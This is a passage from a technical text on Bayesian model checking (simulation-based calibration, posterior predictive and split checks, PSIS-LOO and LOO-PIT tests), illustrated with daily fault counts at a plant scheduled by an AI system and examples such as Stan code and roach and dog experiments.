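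SBC results also depend on the prior. Under the plant's normal(0, 10) prior on the log rate, about 2% of the simulated rates would exceed 2^30, the limit of Stan's Poisson generator. An algorithm can fail on such data and still work well on any data the plant could produce.

### Calibration around the real data

In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) respond by starting from the posterior instead of the prior. The modeller fits the model to the real data, draws parameter values from that fit and simulates a new data set from them. The modeller then fits the model to the real and simulated data together and ranks the original values among draws from this second fit. The rank argument still applies, because the posterior from the real data serves as the prior for the simulated data.

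Over 500 simulations, ordinary SBC showed no noticeable problem with either the centred or the non-centred version of a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations. Posterior SBC, applied to two particular data sets, found a problem with each version. Where the groups were similar and the measurements noisy, the centred version often overestimated τ, the variation between groups. Where the groups differed widely and the measurements were precise, the non-centred version gave too little probability to high values of τ and μ. The second error is more dangerous in a safety case because it understates how bad the worst group might be.

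Stan's usual warnings also flagged the problems in these examples, but they do not give the direction or size of the bias, and they are not always right. Säilynoja and colleagues point out that R-hat can miss the bias in a funnel even with very long chains, and that some divergences are false alarms. They also expect posterior SBC to detect numerical errors in a differential equation solver, which the usual diagnostics miss because the errors distort the posterior itself. That would be valuable for world models built on physics, but they did not test it.

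Posterior simulation-based calibration (SBC) requires hundreds of fits, though concentrating on realistic parameter values can make each one faster. For a model of hare and lynx populations, 250 rounds of ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours and suggested a problem. Posterior SBC ran 500 rounds in 2.5 hours and found no problem for the historical data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a related proposal to make SBC more stable by adding small portions of real or simulated data.

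Posterior SBC uses the real records, but it cannot detect reality A because the records affect only the fitted rate, and all the new data are Poisson.

### From the code to the model

When a fit fails, the most informative test is to simulate data from the model, using parameter values close to what the real records suggest, and fit the model to the simulated data. If that fit also fails, misspecification can't have caused the second failure. If the model fits several simulated data sets well and fails only on the real records, misspecification becomes the most likely cause. The engineers can then check possible causes, starting with those that are easiest to rule out.

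1. Check the code. Gelman and colleagues suggest short runs of about 200 iterations while looking for the fault. Strip the model down until it fits, then add the parts back until the trouble returns. Run SBC on the suspect part, ideally with a simulator that somebody else wrote.
2. Check the algorithm. Plot the warm-up phase, start the chains from prior draws, and make the sampler take smaller steps. If the warnings persist but the estimates look reasonable, posterior SBC can measure the bias.
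3. Change the parameterisation. If the non-centred version fits and the centred one does not, the failure was no evidence against the model. Repeat the prior simulations afterwards, because a rewrite can change the prior by accident.
4. Question the model. Plot what each stuck chain predicts next to the real records. Chains that predict nonsense suggest poor starting values or a prior that is too wide. If each chain fits a different part of the records, the model probably lacks some structure that the plant has. A parameter that ranges over its whole prior needs better data or firmer prior knowledge, or it should go.

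Gelman and colleagues caution against tweaking a model haphazardly until the warnings stop, and they want modellers to state that any prior they tighten to speed up fitting adds information. For the plant, such a prior may also change the estimated probability of a ten-fault day. If two priors both fix the fitting problem but put that probability on opposite sides of the limit, the records are not enough to determine whether the plant meets its specification.

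## Compare the fitted model's simulations with the data

A successful fit gives the engineers the right posterior for their model, whether or not the model is right. To test the model against the plant, they simulate from it again, this time with fault rates drawn from the posterior, and compare the simulated records with the real ones. Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check:

1. Choose a test statistic T, a number that summarises a whole data set, and compute it for the real records.
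2. Draw a value for each parameter from the posterior.
3. Simulate a data set of the same size with those values and compute T for it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and see where the real value of T falls among the simulated ones.

The simulated data sets are draws from the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

Here y is the real data set and y_rep a replicated one. The only change from the prior predictive distribution is that the posterior p(θ | y) has replaced the prior, so the simulations vary much less and the comparison can be much stricter. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations in which the statistic is at least as large as in the records:

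p = Pr[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y]

A value near 0 means that the model almost never produces a T as large as the real one, and a value near 1 means that it almost never produces one as small. In Stan, a few lines added to the plant's program do the work:

```stan
generated quantities {
  array[D] int faults_rep;                // one replicated record
  for (d in 1:D) faults_rep[d] = poisson_rng(lambda);
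  real T_rep = variance(to_vector(faults_rep)) / mean(to_vector(faults_rep));
  real T_obs = variance(to_vector(faults)) / mean(to_vector(faults));
  int at_least = T_rep >= T_obs;          // its average over draws is p
}
```

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) traces the method to Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984, who used the posterior predictive distribution where Box used the prior one. In 1996, Gelman, Meng and Stern extended it to statistics that depend on the parameters as well as the data, such as the average squared distance between the daily counts and a fault rate drawn from the posterior.

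### A hundred days from reality A

Suppose the plant has 100 days of records produced by reality A, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The table compares a typical 100-day record with what the engineers would expect from a Poisson distribution with a rate of 2.

| Faults in a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days on record | 25 | 24 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
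| Days expected | 13.5 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The record contains 200 faults, and its three worst days had seven, eight and nine. Nobody at the plant has yet seen a day with ten. With the gamma(4, 2) prior, the posterior for the fault rate has a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Five test statistics then give very different verdicts on the same model:

| Test statistic | Records | Simulations (mean ± standard deviation) | p |
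|---|---|---|---|
| Mean faults per day | 2.00 | 2.00 ± 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Variance divided by mean | 1.88 | 1.00 ± 0.14 | below 0.00001 |
| Days without a fault | 25 | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 0.006 |
| Faults on the worst day | 9 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Days with ten or more faults | 0 | 0 in 99.5% of simulations | 1 |

The model passes the check on the mean because it was fitted by matching the mean. If there had been 300 faults, the posterior would have moved to a rate of 2.98, and p would still have been about 0.47. But fitting cannot move the ratio of variance to mean towards 1.88, because a Poisson distribution has a ratio of 1 whatever its rate.

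The records are too short for the last row, the count of days with ten or more faults, to be a useful check, even though the specification is about such days. More than half of all 100-day records from reality A contain none. When the real count is zero, every simulated count is at least as large, so p is 1 by construction and is not evidence for the model. The worst day is a better statistic and does raise some suspicion, but a single extreme value is noisy. The variance ratio uses all 100 days, and it is relevant to the specification because extra variance usually means more very bad days.

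So the engineers want statistics that the parameters were not fitted to match directly, that are relevant to the specification, and that they can calculate from the available records. On the first criterion, Gabry and colleagues recommend statistics "orthogonal to the model parameters". Their air pollution models assume a normal distribution, which has parameters for its centre and spread but none for its asymmetry, so they compared the skewness of real and simulated measurements. The model with a single regression line for the whole world failed this check completely, and the one that grouped countries by their measured pollution came closest to the real skewness.

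In reality B, the result depends on whether the records include a breakdown. About 90% of 100-day records don't, and their daily fault counts really are Poisson, so these statistics have nothing to detect. If the records do include a breakdown, the worst day has about 20 faults, far more than any simulation from a model with a rate near 2 will produce.

### Why p-values crowd around one half

The check on the mean uses the records twice, to fit the rate and then to judge the fit. This has a cost that is easiest to see in a model simple enough to have a formula. Moran and colleagues take n measurements, model them as normal with unknown mean and known variance σ², and use the sample mean ȳ as the test statistic. The p-value is then

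p = 1 − Φ( (ȳ − m) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the posterior mean, and ρ is the weight that the posterior gives to the data as against the prior. As n grows, the gap between ȳ and m shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the denominator shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The fraction therefore goes to zero and p goes to 0.5. Nothing in this depends on the data being normal. When Moran and colleagues drew the data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean at all, the p-values gathered around 0.5 just the same.

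A p-value is calibrated if, when the model is correct, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.05 then rejects 5% of correct models. Posterior predictive p-values generally aren't calibrated. Moran and colleagues restate a 2000 result by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura showing that the degree of miscalibration depends on the statistic. If the statistic is perfectly correlated with the parameter estimates, the p-value converges to 0.5 whether the model is right or wrong. If the statistic is independent of them, the p-value is calibrated in large samples.

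Most statistics lie in between, like the number of days without a fault. A lower fault rate would produce more such days, so a rate a little below 2 could account for some of the 25 observed. The engineers can rule out this explanation with a test that doesn't use a fault rate. If the Poisson model is right, then given 200 faults in 100 days, each fault is equally likely to have occurred on any of the days. The engineers can therefore scatter 200 faults over 100 days at random and count the empty days. They would find 25 or more in roughly one trial in 10,000, whereas the posterior predictive check gave a probability of 0.006. That probability is about sixty times larger because the check uses the data twice, which makes the evidence against the model look weaker than it is.

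### Is an uncalibrated p-value a defect?

In 2000, Bayarri and Berger, and Robins and his colleagues, treated this as a fault to repair, since a check that rarely rejects correct models may also rarely reject wrong ones. Bayarri and Berger proposed removing the test statistic's information from the posterior before simulating. Robins and his colleagues proposed recalibrating the p-value by computing p-values for many replicated data sets and ranking the real data's p-value among them.

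Both repairs have drawbacks. Removing the information requires a new, often difficult calculation for every statistic; scattering the faults at random works only because the Poisson model is so simple. Recalibration is general, but it can't add information that the original p-value lacks. In the Cauchy example, the original p-value has the same distribution for normal and Cauchy data, so the recalibrated version is uniform for both and rejects the wrong model no more often than the right one.

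Gelman holds that the check describes how the model fails to fit, and that this doesn't require p-values to be uniformly distributed. Gabry and colleagues, including Gelman, call posterior predictive checking "mostly qualitative". On this view, a p-value of 0.50 for the mean doesn't show that the check has malfunctioned, because the model does reproduce the plant's average. The storekeeper needs nothing more from the model, and an engineer interested in the variance should check it directly.

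That seems right for a modeller who is working on the model and will look at many features of it anyway. But the auditor of a safety case reads a list of checks that the model passed and has to judge how strong that evidence is, which depends on how often each check would have failed if the model had been dangerously wrong. Uniformity under the correct model does not establish this, and neither does a good description. The engineers can estimate it by simulating a few hundred 100-day records from reality A, fitting the Poisson model to each, and counting how often p is below 0.05. This would essentially never happen with the mean as the statistic, but it would happen in more than 95% of the records with the variance ratio. These rates are the power of the two checks against reality A, and the safety case should report them beside the p-values.

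### Checking against records held back from the fit

The most direct way to avoid using the data twice is to split them. In the holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues, the modeller fits the model to one part of the data, simulates from the fit, and compares the simulations with the other part. The p-value is

p = Pr[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new]

where the model has seen only y_obs. Moran and colleagues prove that this p-value is calibrated in large samples for statistics that are approximately normal. They also report three experiments on wrong or overfitted models.

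In the first experiment, a regression had 100 coefficients and only 50 data points. When the prior allowed large coefficients, the model overfitted and predicted badly. The holdout check rejected it, but the ordinary check and the two recalibrated versions tested did not. In the second, a model sorted the words of *New York Times* articles into topics. The holdout check began to reject it beyond about 200 topics, while the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 up to 1,000. The third experiment fitted a linear model to data with nonlinear structure. The ordinary check rejected the model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%.

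These large differences depend on the statistics used. All three experiments used measures of overall fit, such as the likelihood, which fitting is meant to improve. Moran and colleagues say the ordinary check would have detected the Cauchy data with other statistics, such as the maximum. The holdout check helps protect a modeller who has picked a poor statistic.

In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) independently arrived at the same method and worked out how much protection it gives. They tested it on the plant's problem, a Poisson model fitted to data with too much variance. In their main example, the mean was 2 and the variance was 201 times the mean. With the mean as the statistic, the ordinary check had almost no power, while the split check detected the problem about 90% of the time. With the average of the squared counts as the statistic,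 both checks had power close to 1 in large samples.

Their theory also covers milder cases, where the model can match the average value of the statistic. As the amount of data grows, the power of a two-sided split check at the 5% level then approaches 2Φ(−1.96/r) rather than 100%. For the plant's mean, r² is the real variance divided by the Poisson variance. In reality A, r² is 2, so the power is 17%. If the real counts varied less than the model assumes, the power would be below 5%.

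To get past this ceiling, Li and Huggins divide the data into many blocks (they recommend about √n for n observations), run a split check in each, and test whether the resulting p-values are uniform. The power of this divided check approaches 1 as the data accumulate, but slowly. By a rough calculation, the divided check on the mean would need about a century of the plant's daily records to have an even chance of exposing reality A, while the ordinary check on the variance ratio needs 100 days.

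Splitting also leaves less data for fitting and checking, as both papers acknowledge. With 50 days held back, the simulated variance ratio has a standard deviation of 0.20 instead of 0.14, so a ratio of 1.88 is 4.4 standard deviations from what the model predicts, instead of the 6.2 found with all 100 days. In one simulation, Li and Huggins fitted a hierarchical model to data whose variance within groups was twice what the model assumed. With a suitable statistic, the ordinary check detected the mismatch more often than any of the split checks did. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, raise the same concern about power and develop checks that leave out one observation at a time, which belong with the cross-validation methods of the next section.

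For a safety case, the best reason to split the records may be to test whether a model fitted to earlier records predicts later ones. Li and Huggins modelled the delays of 327,346 flights that left New York in 2013, using the month, the day of the week and the distance. The ordinary check gave a p-value of 0.132, and a split that took training and test flights from all parts of the year gave 0.626. When they fitted the model to the first half of the records and tested it on the second, the p-value was 0.000. The model described the whole year adequately but could not predict the second half from the first. The AI scheduler will run on future days, so the engineers should fit the fault model to the earlier records and check it against the later ones, and also run the variance check on all the records.

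### Plots, and how they mislead

Plots show more than a p-value, which reduces each comparison to one number. The usual plot draws the distribution of the real data as a thick line over a hundred thin lines, one for each simulated data set. The table of daily counts above shows that the plant has more quiet days and more bad days than the simulations, and fewer in between. The variance ratio only implies this pattern. It suggests that the rate changes from day to day, which the engineers could include in their next model.

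But a plot of a distribution is itself a kind of model fitted to the data, and it can fit badly. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, write that they have often seen students and modellers use a standard plot that was useless or misleading for their data. Density plots are a common example. They replace each observation with a small smooth bump and add up the bumps, which suits continuous data without sharp edges. Wide bumps smooth over a sudden step in the distribution, and narrow ones produce meaningless wiggles. Applied to the plant's counts, a density plot would spread the 25 days without faults into a hill that extends below zero. Histograms can show a step if the bins fall in the right places, but the choice of bins can also create patterns that aren't in the data.

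Säilynoja and colleagues propose testing whether a plot represents the data faithfully before relying on it. For each observation, software computes the share of the plotted area that lies to its left. If the plot is faithful, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a graph of their cumulative distribution stays inside a 95% band around the diagonal. The test takes so little computation that software can run it automatically, warn the user if the graph leaves the band, and suggest another kind of plot.

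In many cases Säilynoja and colleagues prefer the quantile dot plot, which represents the distribution with, say, 100 dots, so that a reader can estimate a tail probability by counting dots. This helps with probabilities of a few per cent, but the plant's specification allows a probability of 0.01%, which is a hundredth of one dot. No plot of the daily counts will show whether the model gets that probability right, and an overlay in which the thick line sits among the thin ones is weak evidence that it does.

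### Real dogs and simulated dogs

One of the earliest checks of this kind is also the subject of a chapter in the 2026 book by Gelman and colleagues. In the 1950s, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller analysed an experiment in which 30 dogs each went through 25 trials. A light came on, and a dog that did not jump out of its cage within a few seconds received an electric shock. All the dogs eventually learned to jump. Bush and Mosteller modelled the probability of a shock as

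Pr(shock) = a^(previous shocks) × b^(previous avoidances)

*Stochastic learning in dogs* (Gelman, 2022) estimates that each shock multiplies the probability of the next shock by a = 0.92 and each successful jump multiplies it by b = 0.78, so the dogs seem to learn more from success. Bush and Mosteller simulated "stat-dogs" from their fitted model and compared them with the real dogs. The blog post *The real dogs and the stat-dogs* (2016) calls this an approximate posterior predictive check because they used a single estimate of each parameter and a single simulated data set.

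The modern version repeats the simulation with many posterior draws. It plots each data set as a grid, with one row per dog and colours marking shock or avoidance, and sorts the rows by the trial of the last shock. In *Posterior predictive checking*, Vehtari and Gelman (2024) add a test statistic, the average number of times a dog switches between shock and avoidance. This statistic meets the standard above because the parameters govern how fast the shocks die out, and none of them directly sets how often a dog is shocked again after avoiding a shock.

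The example also shows how a programming mistake can undermine a check. A simulated dog's chance of a shock on trial 10 depends on what happened to it on trials 1 to 9, so the simulation has to run forward using the dog's own simulated history. Gelman's code does this when he simulates 30 new dogs, updating both the shocks and the avoidances. In the April 2026 version of Vehtari and Gelman's notebook, the code for the corresponding check appears to contain a mistake. It stores the simulated shocks under a name that the model's formula does not use, so the formula still uses the real dogs' shocks. Using the real shocks tends to make the simulated data resemble the real data more than they should.

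The plant's engineers could easily make the same mistake by replaying the historical schedule. The AI scheduler reacts to faults, perhaps by resting a machine that has just failed, so a replay would test the fault model under decisions the scheduler made in response to the real faults, not the simulated ones. A proper replication has to pass each simulated fault to the scheduler and let it choose the next day's schedule.

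### What a pass leaves open

The failed variance check is very strong evidence against the Poisson model. If the model were right, a ratio of 1.88 would turn up less than once in 100,000 records. Passing a check is much weaker evidence for a model, because other models would have passed it too. Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi defended this view of model checking in 2013. They argued that a modeller deduces what the data should look like if the model holds and then tries to refute it, and that surviving the attempt does not make the model true.

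The plant example shows that a model can pass a check even though another model also fits the data. If the engineers replace the Poisson model with the negative binomial, which has a separate parameter for the extra variance, the new model passes the check on the variance ratio. But that check is now much less informative, because the fit adjusts the ratio. In a rival model, half of all days are good, with a fault rate of 0.59, and half are bad, with a rate of 3.41. This model has the same mean of 2 and variance of 4, and it also fits the 100 days of records well.

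The probability of ten or more faults in a day is 0.0059 under the negative binomial and 0.0014 under the rival. Both are far above the limit of 0.0001, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the plant violates its specification. If the specification had allowed one such day in 300, though, the plant would have met it under the rival and violated it under the negative binomial, and the engineers could not have used any of the checks on these 100 days to decide which model to believe.

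## Test the model on observations it was not fitted to

The negative binomial model and its rival both pass the variance check on the plant's 100 days of records, so the engineers can instead compare how well each model predicts days it was not fitted to. Splitting the records once into a fitting set and a test set would leave less data for fitting. Cross-validation reduces this loss by leaving out only a few days, fitting the model to the rest, scoring its predictions for the missing days, and repeating this until every day has been left out. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) omits a single observation each time.

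### Scoring a prediction

The score for one day is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the count that occurred. A Poisson model with a rate of 2 gives a day with nine faults a probability of 0.00019, so that day scores −8.6. The negative binomial of reality A gives the same day a probability of 0.0049, so it scores −5.3. No other probabilities score higher on average than the true ones, which is why statisticians prefer this score to most others.

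The expected log predictive density, or elpd, is the average score on new data, summed over as many observations as the record contains. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, write it as

elpd = Σ ∫ p_true(ỹ_i) log p(ỹ_i | y) dỹ_i

Here y is the record, ỹ_i is a new observation and p_true is the real process. Nobody knows p_true, so LOO uses the real observations in its place, each predicted from all the others:

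elpd_loo = Σ log p(y_i | y_−i)

An elpd is informative mainly when compared with another model's elpd on the same data. In reality A, the Poisson model scores −2.015 a day on average and the true negative binomial scores −1.879. The difference is 0.135 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so the negative binomial typically gives the observed count a probability about 14% higher. Over 100 days, the difference should add up to about 13.5 nats.

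### Leaving out a day without refitting

Fitting a large model once for every observation could take weeks. But the posterior from the full record already contains most of what is needed. If the observations are independent given the parameters, each one contributes a single factor to the posterior, and dividing by that factor removes it:

p(θ | y_−i) ∝ p(θ | y) / p(y_i | θ)

The modeller can therefore keep the draws from the original fit and give each draw θ_s the weight w_s = 1/p(y_i | θ_s). Draws that explain observation i badly now count for more, because observation i had been holding them back. The prediction for the missing observation is a weighted average:

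p(y_i | y_−i) ≈ Σ w_s p(y_i | θ_s) / Σ w_s

This is importance sampling, and it breaks down if a handful of draws carry most of the weight. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry published a remedy for this problem in LOO in 2017, and Vehtari and four colleagues gave a fuller account in 2024. Their method, PSIS-LOO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 190 out of 4,000. This family describes the upper tail of almost any distribution. The method then replaces those weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, so that no single extreme draw dominates.

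The shape of the fitted curve is Pareto k. For positive k, the chance of a weight above w falls roughly as w^(−1/k), so a larger k means a heavier tail. The weights have a finite variance only if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean only if it is below 1. The number of draws needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly as 10^(1/(1−k)). That is 100 draws at a k of 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. Turning the formula round gives the largest k that S draws can support, and the working limit is

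k < min(0.7, 1 − 1/log10(S))

With 1,000 draws the limit is 0.67. With Stan's usual 4,000 the formula gives 0.72, but the limit is capped at 0.7 because above that the required number of draws grows so quickly that a longer run helps little.

In Stan, the plant's program only has to record each day's log probability:

```stan
generated quantities {
  vector[D] log_lik;              // one value per day, for PSIS-LOO
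  for (d in 1:D) log_lik[d] = poisson_lpmf(faults[d] | lambda);
}
```

For this small model, k has a formula. A day with y faults gives the rate λ the weight y! × e^λ / λ^y, and the posterior from 200 faults is a gamma distribution with shape 204. With enough draws, k for a busy day is y/204, so the worst day on record, with nine faults, has a k of 0.04. This is the day's share of all the faults, counting the prior's four, so Pareto k measures how much the posterior depends on one observation.

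A low k therefore doesn't mean that the model is good. In reality B, if one day out of 1,000 had a breakdown with 20 faults, its k would be about 0.01, because 2,000 other faults determine the rate. The Poisson score for that day would be about −30, which is terrible, and the low k would mean only that PSIS-LOO had calculated the score accurately.

### Three causes of a high k

When k is high, the effective number of parameters helps to find the reason. It is the amount by which the model predicts the observations better when it has already seen them:

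p_loo = Σ log p(y_i | y) − Σ log p(y_i | y_−i)

In a well-specified model with weak priors, p_loo is close to the number of parameters, and informative priors make it smaller. If p_loo is far above the number of parameters, single observations affect the fit more than they would if the model were correct, which suggests misspecification. If it is below the number of parameters but large compared with the number of observations (more than a fifth, say), the model is probably just very flexible. Each observation then determines some parameters almost alone, so removing it changes them drastically even if the model is true. If only one or two observations have a high k and p_loo looks normal, the modeller should check those observations for outliers or recording errors.

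The plant's Poisson model has one parameter, but its p_loo on the 100-day record from reality A is 1.8. This is close to the variance-to-mean ratio of 1.88 from the previous check. Both exceed 1 because the daily counts vary more than Poisson counts would, and so shift the estimated rate more. A high p_loo can therefore suggest that a model is wrong even when every k is low, though few people would be concerned by a value of 1.8 instead of 1.

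### Roaches in 262 apartments

Gelman and colleagues devote a chapter of their 2026 book to a pest control trial whose outcome was the number of roaches caught in each apartment's traps. The code is in Vehtari's notebook *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison* (2017), which he has updated for the book. The models predict the count from the treatment, the number of roaches before the trial, and whether the building was restricted to elderly residents.

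| Model | Parameters | p_loo | elpd_loo (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 4 | 273.8 | −5477.7 (700.0) |
| Negative binomial | 5 | 8.5 | −882.0 (38.3) |
| Poisson with an intercept for each apartment | 267 | 165.1 | −629.6 (24.1) |
| The same, with the intercepts integrated out | 5 shared | 4.8 | −878.4 (38.2) |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 9 | 10.2 | −859.1 (37.8) |

The plain Poisson model has four parameters but an effective number of parameters of 274, which is a sign of misspecification. Many of its k values were high at first, and Vehtari corrected them by moment matching, which shifts and rescales the posterior draws until they resemble the posterior without the apartment in question. The negative binomial model's lead barely changed, from 4,573.6 before the correction to 4,595.7 after it.

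The warnings mattered a great deal in the third row. Giving every apartment its own intercept is a common way to allow for extra variance, and this model appears to beat the negative binomial by 274.8, with a standard error of 18.5. But 202 of the 262 values of k were above 0.7. Each intercept depends mainly on one count, so without that count it could take a much wider range of values, which the draws from the full posterior rarely cover. After moment matching, 46 values were still high. When Vehtari refitted both models ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the apartments each time, the lead shrank to 1.7 with a standard error of 6.5, so the large lead was an artifact of the calculation.

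Averaging over each intercept by numerical integration before computing the weights also solved the problem. The weights then depend only on the shared parameters, which the data from one apartment barely affect. All the k values were good, and the score agreed with the tenfold refits.

A modeller who relied on the plots in the previous section would have wrongly trusted the same model. It had one free parameter for every apartment, so its simulated counts matched the real distribution perfectly.

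### How large is the lead compared with its error?

Because elpd_loo is a sum over observations, the difference in elpd_loo between two models is the sum of the d_i, where d_i is the difference in their scores on observation i. Analysts usually estimate the standard error of this sum as √n times the standard deviation of the d_i, where n is the number of observations. They then convert the difference and its standard error into a probability that one model predicts better by assuming a normal distribution.

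In reality A, the daily differences have a standard deviation of about 0.70, so the standard error over 100 days is 7.0 and the expected lead of 13.5 is 1.9 standard errors. On the record from the previous section, with both models at the parameter values of reality A, the lead is 11.4 and the standard error is 5.8. Estimating the parameters would change these two figures only slightly. Under the normal approximation, the probability that the negative binomial predicts better is 97.5%.

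The comparison is less decisive than the variance check, which rejected the Poisson model on the same record with a p-value below 0.00001. The check takes the Poisson model as given, whereas the comparison assumes no model for the future counts and uses only 100 observed differences. Vehtari makes the same point about the roach data. The treatment effect was clearly different from zero in the Poisson posterior, but the Poisson model without the treatment scored 215.8 below the best Poisson variant, with a standard error of 228.3. For the plant, a full year of records would raise the expected lead to 49 and its standard error to only 13.

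The three worst days on the record contribute 7.1 of the negative binomial's lead of 11.4. Over the long run, days with ten or more faults make up only 0.6% of days but supply about a quarter of the lead. In a 100-day record without such a day, both the lead and its standard error tend to be too small.

Sivula and colleagues found that this standard error can be seriously misleading when the models make similar predictions, when outliers distort the models, or when the data set is small. Part of the problem is that each observation helps to fit the models that predict all the others, so the differences are not independent. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution.

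The first can arise when one of two linear regressions includes an extra predictor with no real effect. Sivula and colleagues show that the error of the LOO estimate then stays strongly skewed however much data the modeller collects, with its skewness approaching −2.8. If the noise variance in the models is right, the result can be described with a standard normal number z, whose size measures how useful the predictor looks by chance. In large samples, the smaller model's estimated lead is 1 − z²/2, while its true lead is z²/2. The larger model wins the comparison whenever z is beyond ±1.41, in about 16% of data sets, and those are the data sets in which it will predict worst. The damage is limited because both leads are usually within a nat or two of zero.

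Outliers can bias the estimate itself. As an outlier grows, the error becomes less skewed, but the bias grows faster than the spread, so the normal approximation still gets worse. Replacing it with a bootstrap brought no practical benefit in the paper's experiments. The paper recommends using model checking to find and repair misspecification before comparing scores.

Vehtari and Bockting (2025) show the effect of such a repair in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*. The data are the reaction times of 18 people during a week of restricted sleep. A model in which sleep loss affects each person differently scored 14 higher than a simpler one, with a standard error of 9.7. It predicted almost every observation better, but a couple of outliers produced huge differences. When Vehtari and Bockting replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, whose heavier tails can accommodate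 outliers, the difference in scores rose to 45 and its standard error fell to 8.6.

Their small-data example compares four models of the milk of 17 primate species. The best model led the next by 3.1, with a standard error of 1.1, so under the normal approximation it is nearly certain to predict better. Doubling the standard error, as they suggest for small samples, reduces that probability to 92%. They conclude that the models do not differ practically or statistically. Since version 2.10.0, the R package loo has attached a warning to any comparison with fewer than 100 observations or a difference below 4.

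These limits are rough. Vehtari (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, found a lead of 4.0 over the model without predictors in the version of the analysis for the 2026 book, which used different software and priors. The later version has a lead of 3.3. Doubling the standard error is also a heuristic, based on the equations of Bengio and Grandvalet. Neither warning applies to the plant's record, which has exactly 100 days and a lead of 11.4. Doubling its standard error anyway would lower the probability from 97.5% to 84%, so an auditor should base the case against the Poisson model on the variance check.

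### The best model can still be inadequate

The best model in a comparison can still be poor, because the comparison only ranks the candidates included in it. If the engineers had compared the Poisson model only with a model that makes every count from 0 to 20 equally likely, the Poisson would have scored over 100 higher on the record from reality A, while still understating the risk by a factor of 126. When there are many candidates, the highest score is also partly due to luck.

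The score also weights each day equally, whereas the plant's specification concerns fewer than one day in 10,000. The rival model with good and bad days understates the risk in reality A by a factor of four, yet its expected score over 100 days is only 2.4 worse than the true model's, with a standard error of 2.5. The usual reading is that the two models predict equally well. The engineers could then reasonably use either to forecast tomorrow's repairs, but not to bound the probability of a rare event.

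In reality B, the wrong model can even score higher. Over 100 days without a breakdown, a model that correctly includes a breakdown rate of once in 1,000 days scores 0.1 lower than the Poisson model, because it assigned some probability to breakdowns and none happened.

### Are the predictions calibrated?

LOO can also test a model on its own, without a competitor. For each observation, the modeller computes the share of the leave-one-out predictive distribution that lies at or below the observed value:

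PIT_i = Pr(ỹ_i ≤ y_i | y_−i)

PIT stands for probability integral transform. If the predictions are calibrated, about 10% of observations fall in the lowest tenth of their predictive distributions, 10% in the next tenth, and so on, so the LOO-PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For counts, where each possible value covers a range of probabilities, the modeller picks a random point within that range.

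The plant's record has more quiet days and more bad days than the Poisson model predicts. The LOO-PIT values therefore cluster near 0 and 1, because the predictions are too narrow. If the predictions were too wide, the values would cluster in the middle. Leaving each observation out matters most for flexible models, where an observation used in the fit pulls its own prediction towards itself. This happened with the apartment intercepts, where the PIT values from the ordinary posterior piled up near 0.5.

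Even a perfect model does not produce exactly uniform and independent values, because any two of the predictions are based on nearly the same data. Tesso and Vehtari show that for n observations the covariance between two values shrinks as 1/n, and that the dependence is strongest when p_loo is large relative to n. This dependence makes the values more evenly spread than independent ones would be. Older tests of uniformity, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling, assume independence, so they allow for more irregularity than a correct model produces and reject too seldom.

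Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests, each of which computes a p-value at many points and then combines them:

- POT-C sorts the values. If they are uniform, the i-th smallest of n follows a beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, which gives a p-value for each position.
- PRIT-C counts how many values lie below each of a series of points and compares the counts with a binomial distribution. It suits values that are discrete ranks.
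- PIET-C tests each value separately. Its p-value works out as twice the distance to the nearer end of the interval, so it responds to observations far out in the tails of their predictions.

To combine the p-values, the tests convert each p into tan((0.5 − p)π) and average the results. If p is uniform, the converted value follows a Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that dependence between the values barely changes the chance of a very large average, so the modeller can calculate the overall p-value from the Cauchy distribution without knowing how the p-values depend on one another.

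Tesso and Vehtari simulated 5,000 data sets with 50 groups for each of several settings and fitted a correct model, a smooth curve plus group effects. The table gives the share of data sets in which each test, run at the 5% level, rejected it:

| Curve and data | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling | POT-C | PRIT-C | PIET-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 curve components, 10 observations per group | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
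| 6 components, 10 per group | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 12 components, 15 per group | 0.1% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

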